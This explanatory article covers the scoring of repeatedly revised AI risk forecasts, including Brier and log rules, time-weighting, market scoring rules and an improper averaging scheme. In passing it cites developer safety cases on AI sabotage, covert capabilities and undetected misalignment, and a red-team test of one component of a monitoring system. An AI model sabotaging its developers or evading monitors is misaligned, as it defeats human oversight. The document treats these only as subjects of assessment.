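# Grading AI risk assessments that are revised many times before anything resolves

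## What is being graded, and why do revisions make it hard?

Assessing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating in advance how likely AI systems are to gain dangerous abilities or cause serious harm. Independent forecasters and the companies that build the systems both do this. They usually change their numbers or arguments as new models and test results appear every few weeks or months. A forecast's resolution is the point when its outcome becomes known and it can be scored, and a revision is a dated change before that point. Many AI risk assessments are revised many times before anything resolves, which may take years, and for some it is not clear what resolution would look like.

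### Three kinds of assessment

The easiest kind of assessment to grade is a probability that AI will reach some capability by a stated date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is one example. On 10 November 2026 it gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. The question should have an answer at the start of 2028, although people may well argue over whether some system meets the definition. A grader would also need one number instead of a range, because 65% would score much better than 35% if the AI arrives in time and much worse if it does not.

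A risk rating is a developer's overall judgement of a risk, often expressed in words. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "Very low but not negligible". The phrase includes no deadline or probability. One reader may take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance, and another a 1 in 100,000 chance.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example. Its chapter on misalignment (roughly, AI models acting on goals their developers did not intend) depends on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, which depends on four sub-claims about earlier models, training processes and test results. The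 chapter also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if the models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. In its pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic (2025) went through possible routes to catastrophe and stated how much reassurance for each came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and the company's chances of catching it. A grader of a safety case therefore has dozens of statements to check, most of which are hedged and few of which include a number.

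### Scores that make honesty pay

Only the dated probability can be scored by a formula as it stands, so the theory of grading starts there. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a number. The best known, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, so many authors flip its sign and treat it as a penalty, which again makes lower better.

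Both scores are proper. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explains the idea as a game against Nature. A player with some belief about an unknown quantity announces a probability. Nature then reveals the truth, and the player receives a penalty that depends on both the announcement and the truth. Under a proper scoring rule, the player minimizes the expected penalty, given their belief, by announcing that belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other announcement has a higher expected penalty.

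*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through the case of a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states 0.9, she expects a Brier score of 0.01 seven times in ten and 0.81 three times in ten, for an average of 0.25. If she states her real belief, 0.7, the average is 0.21. The table gives the same calculation for several stated probabilities and three scoring rules.

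| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log penalty | Expected absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 (her belief) | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 |

If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is r and states p, her expected Brier score is r(1 − r) + (p − r)². Her choice of p doesn't affect the first term, which measures how uncertain the event looks to her. The second term is zero when p equals r and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest when she states what she believes, whatever r is.

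The last column scores a forecast by the absolute difference between probability and outcome. This rule looks as sensible as the others, but the more the forecaster exaggerates, the better she does. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) uses it as an example of an improper rule. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus makes the same point with a die. If the score is simply the probability given to the right answer, someone who knows that a six has a 17% chance averages 0.72 by saying so and 0.80 by claiming 5%. Counting how often a forecaster lands on the correct side of one half is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a score gives the same credit to any two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, such as 0.51 and 0.99.

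The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%, where forecasts of catastrophe tend to be. Someone who says 99% and is wrong gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by a further 2.3 if not. If two people put the chance of a disaster at 1% and 0.1%, the Brier score hardly separates them whatever happens, while the log score separates them sharply only if the disaster happens.

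Properness is a guarantee about average scores, so a bad forecaster can easily score well on a single outcome. With many resolved forecasts, a grader can also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a calibrated forecaster says 30%, the event should happen about three times in ten. Calibration is not enough by itself. Regnier (2014), in *Efficient probability sequences*, notes that someone who always states the long-run average frequency is perfectly calibrated but tells nothing to anyone who already knew that frequency. A good forecaster must also discriminate, giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. Both tests need many comparable cases. Weather services have thousands of windy and calm days to compare, but AI will surpass the top human experts for the first time only once, if it ever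 does.

### One hurricane, two series

Before grading a series of forecasts, a grader has to know whether they all concern the same event. Regnier illustrates this with Hurricane Sandy, which reached New York City at the end of October 2012. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center issued probabilities that winds would exceed 34 knots, the threshold for a tropical storm. Regnier took each day's 11 am forecasts and arranged them in two ways.

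| Issued | Chance of such winds on 29 October | Chance of such winds two days ahead | Day meant by "two days ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October | 0.14 | below 0.01 | 27 October |
| 26 October | 0.31 | 0.06 | 28 October |
| 27 October | 0.42 | 0.42 | 29 October |
| 28 October | 0.80 | below 0.01 | 30 October |
| 29 October | 0.92 | below 0.01 | 31 October |

The column for 29 October is a fixed-event forecast, in which the event and its date stay the same and each number replaces the one before. The winds did come that day. The "two days ahead" column is a rolling forecast, in which each number is about a different day. The two columns agree on 27 October, because "two days ahead" then meant the 29th. A day later, the rolling number fell from 0.42 to almost zero, while the forecast for the 29th nearly doubled. Someone who read the rolling column as a series of revisions would conclude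 that the forecasters had stopped expecting the storm the day before it arrived.

It is easy to make the same mistake with a series of AI assessments. The chance of a defined kind of AI before 2028 is a fixed-event forecast as long as the definition stays the same, but risk ratings are mostly rolling. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Four months later, Anthropic used almost the same words about a more recent model. In August 2026, its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", a change that the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights. The models being assessed had also changed, so the company may now rate the same danger higher, it may have been assessing a more dangerous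 model, or both.

Forecasters can also swap the event without meaning to mislead anyone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By November the group's headline milestone was the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which must also replace the best human researchers. A chart of the headline dates would mix forecasts of two different events.

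### What revisions add to the problem

Even with a true fixed-event series, a grader has to decide which version counts. The same forecasters' hurricane forecasts for the same day have a Brier score of 0.74 when issued on 25 October, 0.34 on 27 October and 0.006 on 29 October. Grading only the last version makes the forecasters look very accurate, but they issued it at 11 am for a period that had begun at 8 am, too late for anyone who needed a day to prepare. Grading only the first penalizes them for lacking information that nobody had at the time. The plain average over the five days is 0.32, and a grader could also weight some days more than others.

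The trouble is worse with documents, since a small edit can change what the author has claimed. Anthropic published a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and amended it on 10 April. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), one amendment clarified that testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader on 8 April could have thought the test was more thorough than it was.

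Forecasters who start or update at different times are hard to compare for a related reason. A newcomer whose first forecast, on 29 October, copied the official 0.92 would score 0.006, against 0.32 for the forecasters who had been at work since the 25th. The newcomer had more information and an easier task. The algebra above gives a rough measure of the difference in difficulty. An honest forecaster who believes the probability is 0.42 expects a Brier score of 0.24, and one who believes it is 0.92 expects 0.07, however skilled either of them is. Regnier reviews studies of volunteer forecasters of world events and of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, which also found that scores improved as the event drew closer. Comparing scores means little unless the forecasts have the same lead time, which is the interval between a forecast and the event.

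Even when lead times match, it takes many outcomes to tell which of two competent forecasters is better. Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, using one forecast from each source before every game. Their method lets an observer check the running difference in Brier scores at any time without increasing the risk of a false conclusion. The betting odds scored better on average, but the difference became clear only from about the ten-thousandth game. No two forecasters of AI capabilities have nearly that many resolved questions in common.

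Often nothing resolves. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that no one deliberately slows development much. If someone does, the forecast can't be scored. Ratings of catastrophic risk are harder still to grade, because the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence. An uneventful year is 99% likely if the yearly risk is 1% and 90% likely if it is 10%, so it favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

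Reviewers can grade the argument instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic's ratings of the risk from AI that automates research and development. In its May review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion of "very low" risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, was more mixed. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews are informed opinions about reasoning and evidence, and a later outcome may not show whether they were right either.

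Forecasters can also grade smaller predictions that have already come due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario's claims about 2025 and found quantitative progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A later note, based on data up to July, revised that interim grade to closer to 75%.

The hardest thing to judge from a revised forecast is whether the forecaster has learned something or is avoiding blame. Large jumps don't prove that the forecasting is bad. Regnier quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote that "efficient forecasts appear jagged because they incorporate all news quickly", while a smooth series can mean that the forecaster is incorporating news slowly. Forecasters can also change their reasoning while their numbers stay nearly flat. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed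 their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but changed their preferred method of reaching them.

Less than three months later, the same group moved its dates sharply. Lifland and colleagues said the main cause was a METR estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress. They also disclosed that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now inferred. The revision looks like learning, but that low probability also counts against the earlier model, so the old number has to stay on the record. Anthropic's August report is a harder case because it updates the threshold for the automation of AI research, where METR thought an early warning line might already have been crossed. A developer may redraw a threshold because the old one measured the wrong thing or because it had become awkward, and the final rating would look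 the same either way.

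## How can a series of revised forecasts be turned into one score?

The usual answer is an average. For every day that a question is open, the grader takes the forecaster's standing forecast, meaning the latest one she has given, and works out its Brier score. The daily scores then go into a weighted average:

score = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_T d_T) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_T)

Here T is the number of days, d_t is the Brier score for day t, and w_t is that day's weight. The grader has to choose the weights and decide what to enter for days before a forecaster's first forecast.

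An average like this is still a proper score. Honesty gives the lowest expected penalty on each day, so it also gives the lowest expected total, as long as the grader fixes the weights in advance and they don't depend on the outcome. The grader also must not apply a nonlinear function to the average. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that this generally makes a proper score improper, so a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to her score. Properness concerns only which number a forecaster states. It gives her no reason to start early, and several of the rules below handle start times badly.

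### One question under seven rules

Suppose a question is open for ten days and resolves Yes. Forecaster A says 65% throughout. Forecaster B says 40% for five days, then 95% for five. Forecaster C makes no forecast for eight days, then says 90% for the last two. A's daily score is always (1 − 0.65)² = 0.1225, so A gets 0.1225 under every rule. The table shows the scores for B and C, where lower is better.

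| Rule | Weight of day t | Score for a day without a forecast | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last forecast only | All on day 10 | None | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| Average over active days | Equal | None | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| Mean daily Brier score | Equal | Average of the others' scores that day | 0.181 | 0.141 |
| Missing days as ignorance | Equal | 0.25 | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| Square-root rising weights | √t | 0.25 | 0.136 | 0.184 |
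| Linear rising weights | t | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| Linear falling weights | 11 − t | 0.25 | 0.263 | 0.237 |

Each of the three comes first under at least one rule. B ranks above A if the first five days carry less than about 34% of the total weight. They carry 27% under linearly rising weights, which puts B ahead, and 37% under square-root weights, which puts A ahead, even though the two rules look similar.

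One question proves nothing about skill, whichever rule the grader picks. If the question had resolved No, A would have scored 0.4225. B would have scored 0.531 under equal weights, 0.700 under linearly rising weights and 0.9025 on the last forecast alone. If A's 65% was exactly right, the question had a 35% chance of resolving No.

Grading only the last forecast is simple, but that forecast may come too late to be useful, as with the hurricane. It would also let B publish any numbers at all on the first nine days without affecting its score. Beuoy (2026) notes in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* that people often judge election models by their last forecast. Sports fans often judge a model by its worst moment instead, such as its forecast when the New England Patriots were down 28–3 in a Super Bowl they went on to win.

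The average over active days gives credit for every day that a good forecast stands. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 earlier studies, 19 of which used this average. The weakness of this method is that a forecaster can get a good score by skipping the hard days, as C does with a score of 0.010.

Under the mean daily Brier score, an absent forecaster gets the average score of everyone who had a forecast that day, so people have a reason to join only if they expect to beat that average. But the others' average usually improves as news comes in, and an absentee shares in the improvement. When B moves to 95% on day six, C's score for being absent improves from 0.241 to 0.063. C ends up with a better score than B, who forecast throughout and produced the improvement.

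Scoring each missing day as a 50% forecast, which gets 0.25, removes this free ride. Forecasters then have to know something to do better, except on questions about rare events, where 50% is a poor stand-in for ignorance. If the question is whether some catastrophe will happen this year, anybody can enter 1% on the first day and avoid nearly all the penalty without any insight.

*FutureSim* (2026), a test in which AI agents revise their forecasts as past events replay, uses a related rule. It averages a daily skill score, where higher is better, and counts each day before an agent's first forecast as zero. A second version subtracts the average skill score of the other agents with a forecast that day. Forecasting platforms also average scores over time. Metaculus, for example, weights each forecast by how long it stood (*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, 2025).

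Weights that fall over time suit a grader who wants early warnings, because most of the score then depends on the days when forecasters know least, and they gain little by following the news towards the end. Falling weights can also arise by accident. If a forecaster is rewarded when the event happens and cares less about distant rewards, her score in effect counts more in the outcomes where the event comes early. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that a strictly proper score then stops being proper. A schedule fixed in advance avoids this problem if the question cannot resolve early.

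A grader can also report a separate score for each lead time, averaged over many questions, instead of combining the days. Readers can then look up the score for the lead time that matters to them. In the example, A scores 0.1225 at every lead time, while B scores 0.36 in the first half and 0.0025 in the second. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) did this for prices in a betting market on temperatures. The scores improved slowly between 48 and 30 hours before the outcome and much faster in the last 12 hours, which a single average would not show.

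The drawback is that there are many numbers to compare, and they aren't independent. Someone who checks ten lead times will often find one at which their favourite wins by luck. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) notes that most forecast comparisons cover a single lead time. Its test covers many at once, and has to correct for searching across lead times and for the dependence between them.

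### Are late errors worse than early ones?

Schuler and colleagues make the main case for giving later forecasts more weight. They define foresight as the ability to predict accurately, "where accuracy becomes continuously more important over time". Forecasting generally gets easier as information accumulates, so a late error is a worse sign than an early one. They conclude that a forecaster who starts out wrong and ends up right has more foresight than one who does the opposite. The second forecaster was probably lucky at first, since someone with insight would have had no reason to abandon a correct view as the evidence for it grew.

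This is plausible for a single question but less convincing as a general rule, because easy conditions don't necessarily tell forecasters apart. If nearly everyone is at 95% or above on the last day, that day's forecasts help identify the careless but are little help in identifying the best. A day is more useful for finding talent when more of the difference between forecasters comes from skill. That share could well be greatest midway between a question's opening and its resolution, when good forecasters have seen what the news implies and others have not.

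Schuler and colleagues also consider the reply that an accurate early forecast is worth more because people can still act on it. They answer that early accuracy helps decision-makers consistently only when it comes from foresight, because lucky early forecasts will eventually be followed by unlucky ones. They add that managers often reverse good decisions after a later, worse forecast.

The first answer doesn't justify giving early days less weight, because luck averages out over many questions under any set of weights. A forecaster who is right early on hundreds of questions has shown the most useful kind of skill. The second answer is better, but it depends on whether the decision can be undone. If a decision-maker can easily change course until day ten, B's late 95% is very valuable and the early 40% does little harm. If she has to commit on day three, she will hear 65% from A and 40%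 from B, and B's later forecasts won't help her.

The weights should depend on the purpose of the score. To measure how useful the forecasts were, a grader could weight each day by the importance of the decisions people had to make that day, as long as she sets the weights in advance. For a hurricane, most of the weight would go to the days when there is still time to evacuate. Rising weights may still be better for identifying skilled forecasters, but that needs to be tested.

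### What the simulation and the tournament found

Schuler and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. One is a simulation in which they gave each of 200 imaginary forecasters a known level of foresight and had them forecast ten yes-or-no questions, each open for 90 days. They varied how information arrived (steadily, mostly early, in a burst halfway through or in a rush at the end) and how often forecasters held back their first forecast, either strategically or for other reasons. They ran each of the 16 resulting conditions 1,000 times, then checked how closely each score tracked the forecasters' true foresight.

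Every score that accounted for missing days did better, on average, than the mean over active days. The differences among those better scores were small, but weights that rose linearly, as a square root, or logistically (climbing steeply around the halfway point) gave more stable results than the alternatives, including exponential weights, which put about 63% of the total on the last day.

Two details weaken the case for rising weights. The argument for them starts from the flow of information, yet matching the weights to the way information arrived made no visible difference. More importantly, the simulation was set up so that forecasters with more foresight also tended to start earlier. When the correlations between forecasters' traits were set to zero, the rising weights lost their advantage over the other scores, including the simple average over active days. The authors' explanation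 is that the time-weighted scores pick up information about foresight from delays in starting. The simulation therefore shows that penalizing late starters helps if good forecasters start early, but it gives much less support to the idea that late errors deserve extra weight.

The second kind of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. The questions stayed open for an average of 112 days.

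Here too, the treatment of missing days mattered far more than the weights. Schuler and colleagues regressed the scores on one another, and a coefficient of 1 means two scores rank forecasters in almost the same way. The coefficient was 0.99 between the score with linearly rising weights and the score with equal weights that treats missing days as ignorance. It was only 0.63 to 0.69 between the average over active days and the other scores.

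The choice of score can change practical conclusions. Short training in probability and working in teams both improved forecasters' average score over active days, in line with well-known earlier findings, but neither had a detectable effect on any of the scores that fill in missing days. One proposed explanation is that training and team meetings take time and so delay forecasts. If so, the training may still have improved the forecasts people eventually made.

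### Is it circular to reward the superforecasters?

Schuler and colleagues recommend linear rising weights as the default, partly because superforecasters do best under them. Superforecasters are the top 2% of forecasters in the tournament, whom the organisers grouped into elite teams. The table shows how strongly membership of those teams was associated with a lower (better) score under each rule.

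| Rule | Association with superforecaster teams |
|---|---|
| Average over active days | −0.56 |
| Mean daily Brier score | −0.73 |
| Equal weights, missing days as ignorance | −0.78 |
| Square-root rising weights | −0.82 |
| Linear rising weights | −0.85 |

The organisers picked these people for their past performance, and the research that established the label measured performance by the average over active days. That rule is at the top of the table, with the weakest association. It would have the strongest if it simply favoured people selected with it, so the argument is not circular in the crudest sense.

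The argument that linear weights measure foresight best is still partly circular. It assumes that the superforecasters have the most foresight, and the main evidence for that is their record under the score that linear weights are meant to replace. Superforecasters were also unusually committed, so a rule that merely counted the days on which people had a forecast might favour them as well. Of the 0.29 difference between the first row and the last, 0.22 comes from treating missing days as ignorance and only 0.07 from the rising weights.

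A better test would rank forecasters by each rule on half of the questions and check which ranking best predicts accuracy on the other half, where everyone would forecast on the same days. Schuler and colleagues ran all their analyses on the same data they used to compare the rules, and call for further validation. Until someone runs such a test, equal weights, with missing days scored as ignorance, look like a reasonable default for finding good forecasters. They are easier to explain than linear weights and give almost the same ranking.

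### Paying for each improvement

All of these rules grade each forecaster separately. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed grading each revision by how much it improves on the forecast before it, no matter who made that one. He calls this a market scoring rule. There is one public forecast at any time, and anyone may change it. With the Brier score, the person who makes a change eventually receives

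payment = (previous forecast − outcome)² − (new forecast − outcome)²

The payment is negative if the change made the forecast worse, so participants have to put down a deposit. Someone making a single change still does best by reporting her true belief. She can't affect the first term, so her best strategy is to minimize the expected value of the second, and under a proper score she does that by reporting what she believes.

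Suppose the public forecast starts at 50%, A moves it to 65%, and B moves it to 40% and later to 95%. When the question resolves Yes, A receives 0.25 − 0.1225 = 0.1275. B loses 0.2375 on the first change and gains 0.3575 on the second, for a total of 0.12. Together they receive 0.2475, the same amount one person would have received for moving the forecast straight from 50% to 95%. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, shows that this always holds, because the score for every forecast in between is added once and subtracted once. The sponsor's cost therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part.

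The same cancellation is a weakness when there is only one forecaster. If B had been alone, the total would have been 0.2475 whether B moved to 95% on day six or day ten, so the rule is then equivalent to grading the last forecast. A market scoring rule encourages early revisions because a rival might make the improvement first, but a company that is alone in rating its own system has no rivals. When there are rivals, a forecaster who plans several revisions could try to mislead the others first and then gain points by correcting them.

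Beuoy's method also makes forecasters compete, by treating them as imaginary gamblers who bet against each other every time a forecast changes. The Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to stake, sets the size of their bets. His example is a basketball game that the home team wins. At the start of the four quarters, Bob puts the home team's chance of winning at 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, while Alice puts it at 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. Both have an average Brier score of 0.145. But Bob twice moves to a number that Alice had already reached, and he loses $9.45 of his $50 to her.

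In Beuoy's simulations, this method was generally better than average Brier or log scores at telling a correct model from an incorrect one. However, because Bob and Alice agree by the last quarter, Alice would have won the same amount if the home team had lost. In a case like this, the method measures who reached the shared view first, which is only worth knowing if that view is sound. The time between revisions also doesn't affect the result. If A and B from the earlier example bet $50 each in this way, B ends with about $53 and A with $47, whether B held the 40% forecast for five days or five minutes.

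### Combining many questions

Questions in a tournament are rarely all open for the same length of time. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes how the same US intelligence tournament compared competing forecasting systems despite this. The organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so that each question counted equally. One day of a ten-day question therefore had ten times the weight of one day of a hundred-day question.

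Merkle and Hartman show how to split such a weighted average into parts:

weighted Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. To find the other two parts, the grader groups forecasts with similar probabilities, such as those near 80%, and calculates the weighted share of events that happened in each group. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and its weighted share. Discrimination, where higher is better, is the average squared gap between a group's weighted share and the overall share.

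The choice of weights can greatly change a forecaster's miscalibration score. Suppose she says 80% every day on two questions, one that lasts ten days and resolves Yes and another that lasts a hundred days and resolves No. If every day counts equally, the event happened in 9% of her 80% forecasts, and her miscalibration is 0.50. If each question counts equally, it happened in half of them, and her miscalibration is 0.09.

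Merkle and Hartman applied the method to four systems that had each made daily forecasts on 76 questions, using a scale from 0 to 2 on which lower is better. The second system had the best overall score, 0.320. The first had the worst, 0.353, because it was poorly calibrated, even though it had the best discrimination. With the second system's calibration, it would have scored about 0.31, the best of the four. Someone choosing a system might therefore have done best to take the first one and correct its probabilities.

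The questions had little in common, and labels such as "option A" meant something different in each, so the method shuffles the labels many times and averages the results. The published margins of error reflect only this shuffling, so they don't show how the systems would have fared on a different 76 questions. The method also can't handle missing forecasts or people who choose when to forecast, unless the grader fills the gaps first.

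### Comparing two forecasters before all the results are in

Questions resolve one at a time, and people want to know which forecaster is ahead before all the questions have resolved. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only if they check it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Checking after every result gives them many more chances to be misled. When Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasts, the chance that an ordinary interval had been wrong at least once rose far above 5% and kept growing.

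Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a band around the running average difference in scores:

average difference after t rounds ± u(V) ÷ t

V measures how much the differences have varied so far. The function u grows slightly faster than the square root of V and is large enough that, with 95% probability, the band contains the true average difference at every moment.

The same mathematics describes a gambler who starts with $1 and bets in every round that the first forecaster is better. If that forecaster is no better on average, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40, so reaching $40 is good evidence that the forecaster is better. In the comparison of baseball forecasts, a gambler who backed the betting odds against FiveThirtyEight would have ended with $2,979, even though the average difference in Brier scores was only between 0.0006 and 0.0027.

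The band is wide when there are fewer results. Choe and Ramdas's simplest formula gives a margin of about 0.30 in either direction for 100 resolved questions, which is five times the difference between A and B under equal weights. Their preferred formula adapts to the data and gives a narrower band when the differences vary little.

A hundred daily forecasts on one question share a single outcome, so they should enter the comparison as one result, for example as one time-averaged score. Overlapping questions cause a further problem, because forecasters have to make later forecasts before they know how earlier ones turned out. For forecasts made three steps ahead, Choe and Ramdas split the series into three interleaved ones (the first contains the first, fourth and seventh forecasts, and so on), test each separately and then combine the evidence. They leave a tight confidence sequence for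 this case as an open problem.

A follow-up, *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024), gives a general method for combining the separate pieces of evidence by first scaling them down. But *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), which tests the calibration of inflation forecasts at several horizons, reports that this kind of correction "severely dampens" the evidence and makes real faults harder to detect. A tournament of overlapping year-long questions would therefore need even more questions than the baseball comparison suggests before a small difference became clear.

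## What goes wrong when an event can happen early but be ruled out only at the deadline?

The question "Will AI do X before 2030?", where X is a clearly defined achievement, resolves Yes as soon as an AI system does X, which could be as early as March 2027. It can't resolve No until the deadline, because nothing short of a permanent and perfectly enforced ban could rule out X before then. The same is true of questions about whether a war, resignation or earthquake will happen by a certain date. A question about an election on a fixed date is different because it resolves when the result is known, whether the answer is Yes or No.

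The answer therefore determines how long the question lasts, and a grader can easily let each day's weight depend on the outcome without noticing.

### How a 10% belief becomes a 74% forecast

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that averaging daily Brier scores from the day a question opens until it resolves is not a proper scoring rule. Two public forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, used versions of this rule.

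In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks after the question opens. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question resolves No after a year. The forecaster states a probability p for the first two weeks and 0 for the other fifty. If the event happens, the question has lasted only two weeks, so her average score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, those two weeks are a small part of the year, and her average is (2/52)p². Her expected score is

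0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

Her expected penalty is lowest when p = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or about 74%. Stating 74% instead of the 10% she believes cuts it from 0.081 to 0.026.

The result is easier to see in odds. Her honest odds are 1 to 9. The first two weeks count 26 times as much after a Yes as after a No, so her best report has odds of 26 to 9, which is 74%. When the event can happen at only one moment, the general formula is

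odds to report = honest odds × (planned length of the question ÷ time until that moment)

Sempere and Lawsen also describe a forecaster who sees a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question. They calculate her best report as 99.86%, but they enter 1% into their formula as 1 instead of 0.01. Her honest odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 730 days gives 730 to 99, or about 88%. They are right that the best report approaches 100% as the question gets longer, but with a 1% risk on the first day, the question would have to last about 27 years before the best report reached 99%.

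Most events could happen at many moments, which makes the distortion smaller. Suppose a question opens at the start of 2027, and a forecaster believes that AI has a 20% chance of doing X each year if it hasn't already. For simplicity, assume X can happen only at the end of a year.

| Year, if AI has not yet done X | Honest forecast | Best report if the average stops at resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 49% | 65% |
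| 2028 | 36% | 42% |
| 2029 | 20% | 20% |

The exaggeration is greatest at the start and disappears by the final year. Someone following these reports would think the forecaster had lost confidence much faster than she had.

The size of the effect on real forecasts is less clear. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021. They think the early consensus forecasts were too high, as the theory predicts. They don't think forecasters were gaming the rule on purpose, since people can also learn bad habits from a faulty score. But one question is weak evidence, and the mass protests against Prayut at the time could also explain the high forecasts.

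The company behind Good Judgment Open told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the US intelligence tournament, but other participants voted not to correct it. The company added that its in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule.

The flaw could also have affected research on how to combine forecasts. The Good Judgment Project "extremized" its crowd forecasts, moving them closer to 0% or 100%. This can improve accuracy, but it can also exploit the scoring rule. If an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards, reporting 75% gives the best expected score. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the overall effect was small. In their examples the flaw is worth 10–20% of the score, while the project reported a lead of 35–72% over other research teams.

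### Counting the days after an early Yes

The solution is to divide by the planned length of the question even if it resolves early. In the two-week example, the expected score becomes

(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²]

The first two weeks now have the same weight whatever happens, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus calls this score truncation. It enters a score of zero for all the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date, and includes those zeros in the average. (Confusingly, Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the faulty practice of cutting the question's length short.)

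Metaculus explains the rule with the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" Suppose the question opens at the start of 2026. Without truncation, the forecasts from 2026 would make up the whole score if someone landed at the end of that year, but only a quarter of it if nobody landed before 2030. A forecaster could exploit this by starting close to 100% and coming down later. With truncation, the forecasts from 2026 count for a quarter either way. In effect, each day is a separate question with equal weight.

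Truncation can make scores look unfair. On the main Metaculus scale, 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. A forecaster who said 80% throughout 2026 and saw a landing at the end of the year would get only 17 for the question. If she kept saying 80% until 2030 and nobody landed, she would get −132. That loss is so large only because she never lowered her forecast as the years went by without a landing.

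On the Brier scale, zero is a perfect score, so a forecaster who can choose her questions could improve her average by picking ones likely to resolve early. A scale on which zero means "no better than chance" largely avoids this problem.

### Rising weights make the fault worse

Schuler and colleagues describe their scores with rising weights as strictly proper. Their formula divides by the total weight of the days on which a question "was forecastable". They define tournament questions as being about the world "at a specific point in time". If every question stays open until a fixed closing date, the grader knows the total weight in advance and the scores are proper. But one of their examples, a question on whether Elon Musk would buy Twitter, had an answer before its scheduled end. If the forecastable days stop at resolution, the formula divides by a smaller total after an early Yes, and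 the scores are no longer proper.

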